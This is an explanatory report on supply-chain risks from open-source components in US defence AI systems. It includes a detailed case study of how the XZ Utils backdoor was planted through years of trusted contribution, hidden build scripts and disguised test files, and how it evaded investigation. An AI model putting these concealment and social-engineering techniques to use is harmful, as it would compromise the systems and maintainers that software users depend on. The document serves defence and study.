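# Supply-chain attacks on the open-source software in defence AI

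## How open-source code enters a military AI system

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute. Volunteers and company engineers write it in public, and other programmers build it into their own products. Most AI software, including the AI software that armed forces use, depends on open-source components. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a component that the target will later install, rather than breaking into the target's computers directly.

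Each open-source project has maintainers, who can accept changes to the code and publish releases. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. Releases go to a package registry, a public service such as PyPI (for the Python language) or npm (for JavaScript), from which developers download them. A program's dependencies are the other software it needs to run. A transitive dependency arrives through another dependency, so a developer may run it without ever having heard of it.

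People unknown to the US Defense Department write part of the code in its AI systems. Some warnings about this rest on attacks that investigators have documented, some on weaknesses that no known attacker has used, and some on conjecture about what a hostile state might do, and it is easy to confuse the three.

### The layers of a drone-video detector

Suppose a contractor builds a program to mark vehicles in video from a surveillance drone. The drone sends frames to a computer on the ground, a neural network draws boxes around the vehicles, and an analyst views the marked frames in a web browser. The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary.

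The lowest layer is the operating system, usually Linux. The contractor will probably ship the program as a container, a sealed bundle containing the program and the system files it needs. Those files include many small libraries for compression, encryption and networking, all of which run even though they have nothing to do with vehicles.

The numerical and vision libraries run on top of the operating system. NumPy handles large arrays of numbers in Python, and a library such as OpenCV decodes the video and shrinks each frame to the size the network expects. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained that the resizing code in some major libraries was so careless that a computer could process a different picture from the one a person saw in the same file. Its example was a photograph of the Georgetown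 campus that turned into a triceratops when shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, the size that one well-known image classifier takes. Defenders can easily stop this trick if they know to look for it.

The training framework, typically PyTorch or TensorFlow, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it recognises vehicles in labelled pictures. Training happens on large computers far from any drone, so a corrupted framework could damage the finished detector without being deployed in the field. The contractor's own code may be much smaller than the framework. Lohn recounts that Google's engineers cut their translation program from 500,000 lines to 500, which relied on TensorFlow's 2.5 million.

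A model loader reads the file of trained weights back into memory. One common Python file format, pickle, can carry instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and similar discoveries a year later. The paper also reports that newer versions of the Keras library have a safe mode for loading, but that for compatibility Keras would still pass model files in an old format to the older, vulnerable code, so updating the software did not by itself remove the vulnerability.

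Serving software such as Triton Inference Server then keeps the model running, accepts frames over a network and sends back the boxes. The web interface displays the boxes, and its developers will have built it from JavaScript packages.

| Layer | Typical component | Who accepts changes to it | Who picks it for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux base image | Maintainers of the kernel and of each library, then the Linux distributor | The contractor, often from an approved set of images |
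| Numerical and vision libraries | NumPy, OpenCV | Each project's maintainers | The contractor's engineers, or a framework that needs the library |
| Training framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Company engineers and outside maintainers | The contractor's machine-learning staff |
| Model loader | Loading code in the framework | The framework's maintainers | Nobody separately: it comes with the framework |
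| Serving software | Triton | The vendor's engineers | The contractor's operations staff |
| Web interface | JavaScript packages | Many maintainers, some working alone | Web developers for the top few, the package manager for the rest |

Transitive dependencies, the packages that other packages need, enter at every stage. When an engineer requests TensorFlow, the package manager, the tool that fetches libraries from a registry, also fetches NumPy because TensorFlow needs it. It then fetches whatever those packages need, until every dependency is present. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering everything from data collection to serving. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 transitive packages. For each line of their own code,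 the projects brought in nearly four lines of dependency code.

The drone detector would need only part of that stack, so 11,508 is too high for it. The count also misses some dependencies. The two researchers did not follow transitive dependencies for components in C and C++, in which much low-level code is written, and they left out links that exist only at run time, such as those to graphics drivers.

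### Who approves what

The people who pick each component, shown in the table, are not necessarily the ones who accept its risk. The Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), a memorandum from its chief information officer, makes the program manager ultimately responsible for the suitability of every off-the-shelf component. The manager may delegate the selection to a system integrator, but should then use the contract to hold the integrator accountable. An authorizing official separately decides whether the whole system may run and, if so, grants an authority to operate.

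Many programmes also draw on Iron Bank, the department's repository of hardened software containers, which scans the containers it holds. But the Iron Bank team tells users in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "does not authorize or approve containers". It gives users an assessment of each container, which they can use to seek their own authorization, so responsibility stays with the programme.

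The maintainer who reviews a change doesn't know that a military system will run it, and the official who authorizes that system hasn't seen the change. Nobody chooses the transitive packages, which other packages bring in as dependencies. The department does tell program managers to weigh the risks of sub-components, and suggests that a software bill of materials, or SBOM (a machine-readable list of the components in a product), would help.

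A list of component names does not show how each component was made. That takes provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who wrote a component, which source it was built from, and how. One user of Iron Bank's Triton container lacked this evidence when the container would not load models from cloud storage, although NVIDIA's commercial version did. In the Iron Bank bug report *Cannot use S3 bucket as model repository*, the user complains that the repository held only the finished server program and no trace of the process that had built it from source. There is no sign of malice, but without provenance the user could only guess at the cause of the bug.

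### What the public record shows

Published evidence about open source in named defence AI programmes is patchy. Project Maven, which uses machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, is close to the example above. Fortune (2018) reported that the Pentagon was using TensorFlow as part of its partnership with Google, but that report covers only one library and is too old to show what Maven runs today.

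NIPRGPT was a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory built for staff on an unclassified network. The laboratory developed it from publicly available AI models, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force, Space Force unveil tool for AI experimentation*. An account on the news platform Nordot adds that the laboratory ran open-source language models on its own machines and did not train them. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) tells users that the system had an authority to operate and that a certified military red team, a group that plays the attacker, had tested both the infrastructure and the models. The FAQ also says that details of the architecture and incident response are not available to the public. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot learn which libraries the system used alongside the models.

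Even less is public about GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, it opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini that the department had cleared for controlled unclassified information. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. All three models are proprietary, but the software that serves them very probably contains open-source libraries, because nearly all such software does. No public list of components seems to exist to confirm this.

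The clearest evidence comes from Iron Bank, the department's own software repository. The Triton bug report shows that it holds open-source model-serving software. In *Explore projects*, Platform One, the Air Force organisation that runs the repository, also lists the Python language, the Airflow job scheduler and JupyterLab, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run code. One JupyterLab container, built for graphics processors, is in a group named "aiml". Platform One describes Big Bang, its platform for building and deploying software, as open source too. NVIDIA's *Currently Designated "Government Ready" Software* includes PyTorch, Triton and the video-analysis kit DeepStream, which would fill several rows of the table above. A container's presence in Iron Bank shows that the department expects some programme to use it, but does not prove that any particular weapon or sensor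 does.

There appears to be no publicly known case of a fielded military AI system being compromised through an open-source component. Lohn's brief and the work by Smith and Ingram both collect past incidents, and neither work includes one. The closest case in Lohn's brief is a 2016 experiment in which a student uploaded packages with names resembling those of popular ones, a trick called typosquatting. The code ran on 23 US government accounts and two US military ones. This proves that military users can install a stranger's code by mistake, but the experiment involved no AI system and no hostile state. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because an armed force that found such a compromise would have good reason to keep it quiet.

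### Three routes in

A hostile state can reach the detector's code by three routes. One is adversary-contributed code, which the state or its agents submit to a project through the ordinary contribution process. It may contain a backdoor, which is code planted on purpose to give its author hidden access or control. In civilian software, a contributor to the compression library XZ Utils spent years earning trust and then planted a backdoor.

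A hijacked release is a harmful version of a genuine package that an attacker publishes using stolen credentials or a compromised build pipeline. The build pipeline is the automated steps that turn source code into a released package, and it often holds the credentials needed to publish it. The public source code may be clean, in which case reviewing it won't reveal the attack.

An undisclosed vulnerability, or zero-day, is an exploitable flaw that someone knows about but nobody has published, so no patch or warning exists. An attacker can exploit one without having written any of the code. Most scanners miss these flaws because they look for ones with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Lohn counted the security advisories for TensorFlow as of early 2021 and found six from 2018, two from 2019 and 34 from 2020. The jump more likely reflects harder searching than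 worse programming. Each of those flaws was in the code for some time before its advisory, and anyone who found it first could have kept it secret.

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) is the standard classification of these attacks. It draws on 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, and presents its findings as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and alternative ways of reaching it as branches. The goal is to get malicious code into an open-source artifact that other people will run. The tree has 107 distinct attack vectors, backed by 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. An attacker can create a new malicious package and advertise it, publish one under a confusingly similar name, or subvert a legitimate package by injecting code into the sources, during the build, or at distribution.

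Adversary-contributed code belongs to the sources branch of the taxonomy. Contributors can read a project's resources and propose changes, while maintainers have privileged access. According to the taxonomy, even anonymous contributors can become maintainers through good work. Insiders are out of scope, so the attacker cannot start out as a maintainer, but the tree does cover attackers who become one. Hijacked releases belong to the build and distribution branches. Developers seem to know least about attacks on the build. Of the 134 developers Ladisa and colleagues surveyed, 120 were aware of malicious packages made from scratch, but only 86 were aware of attacks on the build of a legitimate package.

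Undisclosed vulnerabilities fit poorly in the tree, which covers the injection of malicious code. Its definition of malicious code includes vulnerabilities that an attacker introduces on purpose, for example by deleting an authorization check, but not a flaw that a programmer left by accident and a foreign intelligence service later found. The code could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer who has only the code has to guess at the intention of whoever wrote it.

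### What an attacker could gain

The Defense Science Board's *Mission Impact of Foreign Influence on DoD Software* (2007), written long before the Pentagon had modern AI, lists three aims of an attacker: denial of service, theft of information, and malicious modification of information. All three apply to the drone detector, but the amount of evidence for each varies widely.

Theft is the proven danger from malicious packages, which have repeatedly collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. A backdoored release of the AI library LiteLLM did this in early 2026, in an incident that Cesarano and Monperrus cite. In a defence setting, the most likely target is a developer's workstation or a build server, because those machines have internet connections and hold valuable credentials. A detector on an isolated network is a poor target for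 theft because an attacker would have difficulty getting stolen data out.

An attacker who alters a system's output does not need a way to send data out of it. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers on AI systems are moving from gaining privileges and spreading through a network towards manipulating what the AI component produces. An intruder might flood the analyst with false alarms or lower the detector's accuracy. They add that an attacker who already has access to the system will often find this easier than the mathematical attacks on neural networks that are common in the academic literature. For instance, code in the vision library could blur one region of a frame before the neural network receives it, and inspecting the network's weights would not reveal the change. No public case shows anyone doing this to a military system, so it is still conjecture, though the technique is fairly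 simple.

An attacker could also slow or stop the detector at a chosen moment. The timing is difficult, because software that fails at random gets repaired. Ladisa and colleagues record that malware writers can make their code run only under certain conditions, such as a particular operating system, application state or host program, so a harmful component could in principle stay inactive through testing. Nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows whether it could predict the conditions inside a classified system well enough to use this method.

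### The arithmetic of exposure

How likely is it that at least one component in a large system is bad? Suppose the system has n dependencies, that an attacker has compromised each with the same probability p, and that the cases are independent. Each dependency is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one bad component is what remains:

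1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has 300 dependencies and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. This estimate depends heavily on the probability assumed for each dependency and on how many packages are counted.

| Probability per package | 300 packages | 11,508 packages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | above 99.9% |
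| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 11% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The recorded compromises are only the ones somebody caught, so counting them gives a lower bound, and nobody knows how close it is to the true number. The figure also needs a stated time period, because a package that was clean last year may be compromised now. A compromised package in a registry harms the detector only if the contractor installs the bad version and the malicious code runs.

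The packages in an AI system do not fail independently. Lohn points out that TensorFlow and most other major machine-learning frameworks use NumPy, so a flaw in NumPy affects them all. In 2019 researchers found a NumPy flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Packages also share maintainers, build services and registries. In the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, the common infrastructure beneath the other layers accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the chosen projects, and compromising a single component there can affect every layer above.

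Sharing of this kind makes compromises rarer but much larger, which the formula does not show. If all 300 packages came out of one build service and were always compromised together, the chance of at least one compromise would fall from 26% to p, or 0.1%, but any compromise would affect all 300. Whatever the pattern of dependence, the chance of at least one compromise lies between p and n times p, which here means between 0.1% and 30%.

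The probability of compromise also varies between packages because attackers choose their targets. Ladisa and colleagues note that a project becomes more attractive as its user base grows, and that even heavily used projects receive little money and few contributions, which makes their maintainers easier to deceive. If the probabilities across about 300 packages average one in a thousand and compromises are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is at least 26%. Small risks therefore add up over long dependency lists, but this calculation cannot be used to estimate the risk to any real system.

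### From foreign software to open source

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, took up the subject after an earlier study of what could happen if America's chips came from foreign factories. That study found that an adversary might cut off the supply or tamper with the chips. Losing the supply is hardly a concern with software, because it is so easy to copy. But the board thought tampering was a worse danger with software than with chips, because a chip factory is very expensive and a programmer needs only talent.

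The board worried mainly about commercial software written abroad. It treated open source as one of several components that vendors might embed in their products, along with code of unknown origin. The board found that commercial and open-source technology had affected the Army's Future Combat System extensively and the F-22 fighter only slightly.

The board was pessimistic about detection. The testing tools of the day caught about a third of the bugs that were eventually found, and raised roughly as many false alarms as true ones. The board doubted that any tool would catch more than half without a major breakthrough, and it pointed out that an adversary could buy the same tools and write code to evade them. Those estimates describe the technology of 2006 and are a poor guide to present tools. The board's point about deniability has held up better. Malicious code can resemble an ordinary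 mistake, so even after it is discovered, its author can plausibly deny any intent, which makes the threat of punishment less effective. Since the department could not do without cheap global software, the board recommended managing the risk rather than trying to eliminate it.

Lohn applied the argument to machine learning in 2021. His brief argues that developers share libraries, trained models and datasets, and trust them far more than they should. Many libraries did not check that a downloaded model was the one its author had published, or checked with a method that cryptographers had broken 15 years earlier. Lohn cited solid precedents for state attacks on conventional software, including Russian and Chinese ones. His case that states might attack machine-learning libraries rested on their opportunity and motive, and he acknowledged that the size of the risk was hard to know. He proposed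 that defence and intelligence agencies list the components their critical systems use most, and that the government keep a repository of known-good versions.

In January 2022, the Department of Defense set out its policy on open source in a memorandum that also covers who is responsible for components. Its two fundamental concerns are that sharing the department's own code might give away important innovations, and that using code maintained by outsiders "potentially creates a path for adversaries to introduce malicious code into DoD systems". The remedy is to manage supply-chain risk carefully, to the same standard as for any other product.

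The department nevertheless endorsed open source. Its programmes are to "Adopt, Buy, Create", in that order. They should prefer existing government or open-source software, then buy proprietary products, and write new software only when nothing on the market meets the need. A blanket refusal to consider open source may conflict with procurement law. The department favours open source because many people can inspect the code and find defects, the department can change it quickly, and programmes are less dependent on a single supplier.

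The department advises against keeping its own separate version of an open-source project, because it would have to maintain that version alone. A programme that follows this advice stays close to the public releases and receives fixes promptly, but it will receive a hijacked release just as promptly unless something blocks it first.

A 2018 law requires steps against information technology suppliers that have obligations to foreign governments, but it exempts open-source software. The department nonetheless tells program managers to be aware that a foreign government might influence a project. It also tells them to consider how the project reviews contributions internally, and what outside reviews or audits might be needed to counter malicious interference. It does not specify how much review is enough, and a manager whose system has thousands of transitive packages would have to judge this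 for each one.

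## XZ Utils: a trusted contributor plants a backdoor

In February 2024, a maintainer of the compression library XZ Utils, who used the name Jia Tan, put a backdoor into it. A programme manager who had followed the department's advice in 2023 and looked at how the project handled contributions would have found it healthier than it had been for years. Its code had moved to GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, and Jia Tan had joined as a second maintainer and was publishing releases and answering questions.

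Lasse Collin and a few helpers designed the XZ file format between 2005 and 2008. It makes files about 30% smaller than the older gzip format does, and programmers came to use it for software archives and the Linux kernel. Other programs use the format by loading its library, liblzma. Collin maintained the project without pay. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that about ten people were active in its chat channel.

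### Two years of useful work

Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. A second patch followed on 29 November, and on 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit (a recorded change to the code) under Jia Tan's name. Cox sees nothing wrong with these early patches, even in retrospect. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) lists one commit from November 2021 as suspicious but leaves open whether it was related to the attack.

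On 22 April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged. By then Collin had accepted four others. On 19 May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness and said Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future. The complaints then got harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin replied the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". On 21 June Ens offered sympathy and asked why he did not hand one of the two versions to somebody else. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

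Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list in this period, compared with 29 who had been active before. Six of the eight were active only in this period. They found no direct link between the other accounts and Jia Tan. The effect of the pressure is also unclear. Cox thinks it worked, but Collin had already mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the messages, so the messages may only have hurried a decision he was already making.

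Most of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages and found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code, and competently reviewed other people's fairly complicated patches. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan contributed over 500 patches across several projects. Only eight commits to XZ were malicious, all of them in 2024, so a reviewer who had examined everything Jia Tan did in 2022 and 2023 would have seen a conscientious volunteer.

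Over the same period Jia Tan gained control of one part of the project after another. The dates in the table are Cox's.

| Date | What Jia Tan gained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation | A necessary step towards maintainer rights |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the address for bug reports | Early sight of complaints |
| By 30 December 2022 | The right to merge code | Changes without Collin's approval |
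| 18 March 2023 | The first release under Jia Tan's control, 5.4.2 | Control of the archives that distributors download |
| 20 March 2023 | Reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free bug-finding service | First sight of bugs that automated testing found |
| 19 January 2024 | The project's web page | Control of what the public read there |

Przymus and Durieux date some of these steps differently, reporting that Jia Tan set up the GitHub organisation on 12 December 2022 and made a first release the next day. Both accounts put the change of control about a year or more before the attack.

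Przymus and Durieux still consider it unclear whether one set of patches was an honest improvement or part of the plan. Someone using the name Hans Jansen submitted them on 22 June 2023. They used "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The stated reason was speed, but the gain was small. The backdoor later depended on ifunc. On 7 July, Jia Tan switched ifunc off in the OSS-Fuzz tests, giving a technical reason that may have been genuine. Jansen disappeared, then returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version. Cox found no other trace of him online.

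In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) accepts that having one exhausted volunteer as maintainer made XZ vulnerable, but points out that well-paid and rested maintainers welcome help from strangers too. Open-source development depends on giving responsibility to people whom nobody in the project has met. Corbet argues that an attacker willing to spend two years on it has a good chance of reaching a position of trust in many important projects.

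### How the backdoor worked

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added new test files to the repository. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to check that it copes with them, and XZ had kept a directory of these since long before Jia Tan arrived. According to its README, people had made many of the files by hand, so no source code existed for them. Two of the new files held a script and some compiled code, both disguised. Cox remarks in *The xz attack shell script* (2024) that a compiled file would have looked suspicious if Jia Tan had simply added it to the repository. The test directory was already full of unreadable files, so it did not stand out there.

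The files did nothing without a build script in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Jia Tan published as version 5.6.0 on 24 February. The script was an altered copy of a standard file. Distributors such as Debian and Fedora, which assemble complete Linux systems from thousands of projects, compiled XZ from the archive instead of the public repository. When a distributor compiled the library, the altered script extracted the hidden script, which checked the machine. The hidden script continued only if the machine ran x86-64 Linux, the most common kind of server, and was using the usual GNU compiler to build a Debian or RPM package, the formats that the largest distributions use. It then added the hidden compiled code to liblzma.

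The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote Linux machines. OpenSSH does not itself use the compression library liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify its server, sshd, to notify systemd (the program that starts and stops services on most Linux systems) when it is ready. The systemd library that handles this notification loads liblzma, so liblzma became a transitive dependency of sshd and ran inside the process that authenticates logins.

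When sshd started, the ifunc feature ran the planted code before the system locked its table of function addresses against changes. The code replaced the address of a function that checks digital signatures with the address of the attacker's version. Anyone who connected could then make sshd run that version by presenting a certificate, which could carry a hidden command.

Only the holder of a particular private key could use the backdoor, according to a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that Patrakov (2024) reposted to the oss-security mailing list. The backdoor checked each command's signature against a fixed public key. If the signature was valid, sshd ran the command before any login had taken place. Otherwise, sshd behaved normally. Przymus and Durieux describe a second use, in which the attacker could log in with any password.

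Requiring a private key kept rivals and criminals from using the backdoor and also made it harder to discover. Defenders normally find vulnerable machines by scanning a network and checking which ones react to a probe. Valsorda concluded that, barring a bug in the backdoor, nobody could write a reliable scanner for it, because a backdoored server responded like a clean one to anyone without the key.

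### What outsiders could have seen

The public repository contained the test files, the ifunc patches and the change to the OSS-Fuzz settings. It also contained a subtle typing error, which Cox dates to 28 February, that switched off XZ's use of Landlock, a Linux feature for limiting what a program may do. The purpose of that change is unknown, because Landlock has nothing to do with the attack on sshd. A careful reader could have caught the typing error, but the test files were binary data that nobody could read, and each had a plausible description. When Jia Tan had to replace two of them on 9 March, he wrote in the commit message that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. Researchers have since run experiments on whether reviewers notice planted code, but XZ had only two possible reviewers, and the attacker was the more active one.

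The archive was public too, and comparing it with the repository would have revealed the altered script, along with many innocent differences. Projects that use the same build tools as XZ routinely include generated scripts in their archives but not in their repositories, so that users don't have to install the tools. Cox judged the alterations, which included a newer version number and copyright year, fairly plausible, in a kind of script that few programmers read willingly. Checking the digital signature would not have helped either. In his statement *xz backdoor*, Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the bad archives, as a maintainer was entitled to do.

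XZ therefore does not fit neatly into one of the three routes. Part of the backdoor arrived as contributed code and part appeared only in a release, as in a hijacking, but the attacker had stolen no credentials. Malka notes that the release archives contained changes that were missing from the source code. Even a reproducible build, which lets outsiders confirm that a package matches its source, would therefore have passed if the checker had used the archive as the source.

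The compiled library contained the extra code as machine instructions, which few people ever inspect. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) point out in *Not In My Git Yard* that tools for finding backdoors in compiled programs still require a lot of manual work. Many suspicious programmers would also have found nothing, because the library did not contain the backdoor if it was compiled straight from the repository or outside a Debian or RPM package build. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought that the restriction to package builds was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

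The attacker had least control over how the planted code behaved when it ran. It slowed down sshd and triggered errors in Valgrind, a standard testing tool that checks a running program for memory errors. On 4 March, nine days after the release, users of Red Hat's distributions started to see Valgrind errors that pointed to the backdoor's entry point. But people who investigate an error in a library normally turn to its maintainer. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix as a diversion, and on 9 March replaced the test files with corrected ones and published version 5.6.1. The errors stopped, and the supposed fix seemed to explain them.

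Gentoo, another distribution, saw crashes in 5.6.0 on the day of its release. Cox attributes these to a real bug in the ifunc patches rather than the backdoor, and Jia Tan fixed it. To anyone watching at the time, 5.6.0 looked like a new release with some early bugs and an attentive maintainer.

### A slow login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running small speed tests on a machine with Debian's development version. While trying to minimise other activity on the machine, he noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on strangers' login attempts, even though these failed immediately because the user names were wrong. In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he recalled that a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, showed sshd spending much of its time in liblzma, in code that the profiler could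 not match to any named function. He then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after he had installed some updates.

Freund measured a failed login at 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. The extra half second came from the backdoor searching the program's tables of function names in memory. At first, the delay disappeared when he started sshd by hand, because the backdoor checked for signs of an investigation and stayed inactive if it found them. Freund worked around these checks and traced the delay to the injected code. He initially assumed that someone had compromised Debian's package, but then found the same changes in the original release.

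On 28 March, Andres Freund privately told Debian and a mailing list for distributors' security teams. Red Hat assigned the backdoor the identifier CVE-2024-3094. Freund published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out, noting that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. By then Florian Weimer, who worked at another company, had extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum had written a script to check from a machine's files whether it was likely to be vulnerable.

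### How far the release had spread

Debian put 5.6.0 into its unstable branch on 26 February and into its testing branch on 5 March. Fedora included it in Rawhide, its permanent development version, and in the beta of Fedora 40. Corbet also lists openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated distribution, through which the code reached people's everyday systems. Ubuntu's development version was also affected. Arch and Gentoo had also adopted the new release, but they do not connect sshd to systemd, so the attack on logins could not work there.

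Jia Tan and others had pushed Linux distributions to adopt the backdoored releases. From 27 February Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about updating Fedora 40. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and messages of support came from several addresses with no other presence on the internet. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu for the same update on 28 March, the day Freund raised the alarm. They may have been hurrying because of a planned change to systemd. On 29 February a developer had proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to slim the library down, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack on any system with the new systemd. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that the attacker knew it was coming.

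Debian reverted to an older version of XZ Utils on 28 March. Two days later it shut down its build machines and began to reinstall them, in case the backdoor had compromised them. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin spent weeks reviewing nearly three years of the attacker's contributions, and published clean releases on 29 May. Przymus and Durieux know of no case where the backdoor was used. Nobody can be sure it was never used, because a successful use would have left little for an outsider to notice.

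### Luck or success

Some people immediately saw the discovery as proof that the open-source model had worked, because someone with no connection to XZ noticed odd behaviour and could trace it to its cause, and volunteers then publicly analysed the attack within days. Others immediately concluded that the world had escaped by chance. Freund himself wrote "We got unreasonably lucky here" in a post that NPR Illinois (2024) quoted to him in an interview. In his LWN comment, he said that the discovery had required a lot of coincidences. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), on Bruce Schneier's security blog, also called the discovery pretty much accidental.

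Corbet accepts both views. He writes that plenty of luck was involved, but that open-source developers have also made sure that a curious person can find out why a system behaves strangely. With a closed product, Freund could still have measured the delay and perhaps found the strange code, but he could not have compared a public repository with the release or looked up who had committed the test files and when. He would have had to complain to the vendor. If the vendor had passed the complaint to the employee responsible for the component, and that employee had planted the backdoor, Freund might have got the same sort of answer as the people who reported the Valgrind errors.

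Openness explains the quick investigation much better than it explains the discovery. It was no one's job to look for what Freund found. The delay was a flaw in the attacker's work, and Jia Tan had already shown with the Valgrind errors that a complaint could lead to a better-hidden version within days. It is hard to say what would have exposed 5.6.1 if it had started as fast as a clean library. But if Freund had not investigated, a half-second delay on a very large number of servers would have annoyed many administrators, and one of them might have investigated a few months later.

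A routine check might have caught the backdoor. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that records which files each stage of a build opens. The paper tests it on the compromised version of XZ with a simple rule that the compiling stage should not open files in the test directory. Foreman printed two warnings, which named exactly the two files with the hidden content. The rule was written with knowledge of the attack, but it is sensible for almost any project and does not depend on that knowledge. Distributors did not routinely run such a check in early 2024.

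Other automatic checks would have struggled. Kokkonis and his two co-authors write that known attempts to plant backdoors in popular projects failed "only by luck and manual review", and that the automated tests projects run on each change cannot detect such attacks. Their own tool, Lily, runs a new version of a program on large numbers of generated inputs and raises an alarm if one of them causes unusual requests to the operating system that the old version did not make. In trials with 13 open-source projects, it detected on average 90% of backdoors in commits and 83% in releases, with false alarms for 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. Kokkonis and colleagues believe it would have prevented real attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, but they do not list XZ among them. XZ would probably have been a hard case, because Lily has to generate an input that activates the backdoor, and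 it could not have guessed a signature made with the attacker's private key.

The backdoor was found by accident rather than through routine checks, so the absence of similar discoveries in other software is very weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. Corbet thinks the same attacker is probably running other operations under other identities. This is conjecture, but it has some basis, since the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation reported in April 2024 that strangers had made similar approaches to JavaScript projects.

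### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the account, and their nationality is unknown. Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, doubts that anyone will ever identify them. The evidence ties the account firmly to the attack. Freund at first considered that an intruder might have taken over an innocent committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over weeks. Collin's confirmation that Jia Tan signed the archives also supports the link between the account and the attack.

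Many observers suspect that a state was behind the backdoor, because the operation took more than two years, needed expertise in several unrelated areas and brought in no money along the way. Corbet calls this speculation but does not think it far-fetched. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, suggested that the style fits APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but no one has published technical evidence for this. A well-funded private group could have done the same work and sold the access. The XZ case therefore proves that a patient stranger can become a maintainer and put a backdoor into basic Linux software, but not that a hostile state has done so.

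### If the release had reached a military AI server

No public report seems to connect the backdoored versions with any defence system, so what follows is inferred from the published conditions under which the backdoor worked. The large computer on which the contractor trains the drone-video detector, or the one that serves the finished model, is very likely an x86-64 machine running a Debian-type or Red Hat-type Linux, and its administrators very likely log in through OpenSSH. The backdoor's author targeted this combination. The small computers aboard drones often use ARM processors, on which the code would not have worked.

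When the backdoor reached users would have depended on their Linux distribution. According to Schneier's blog, it was discovered weeks before it would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker was aiming at Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, due at the end of April. Both estimates seem too early for cautious users, because Debian and Red Hat seldom adopt a new version of a core library in the middle of a stable series. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, both due that April, were in real danger. The conservative systems that defence programmes tend to prefer would probably have received the code with their next major versions, a year or so later, if nobody had found it by then.

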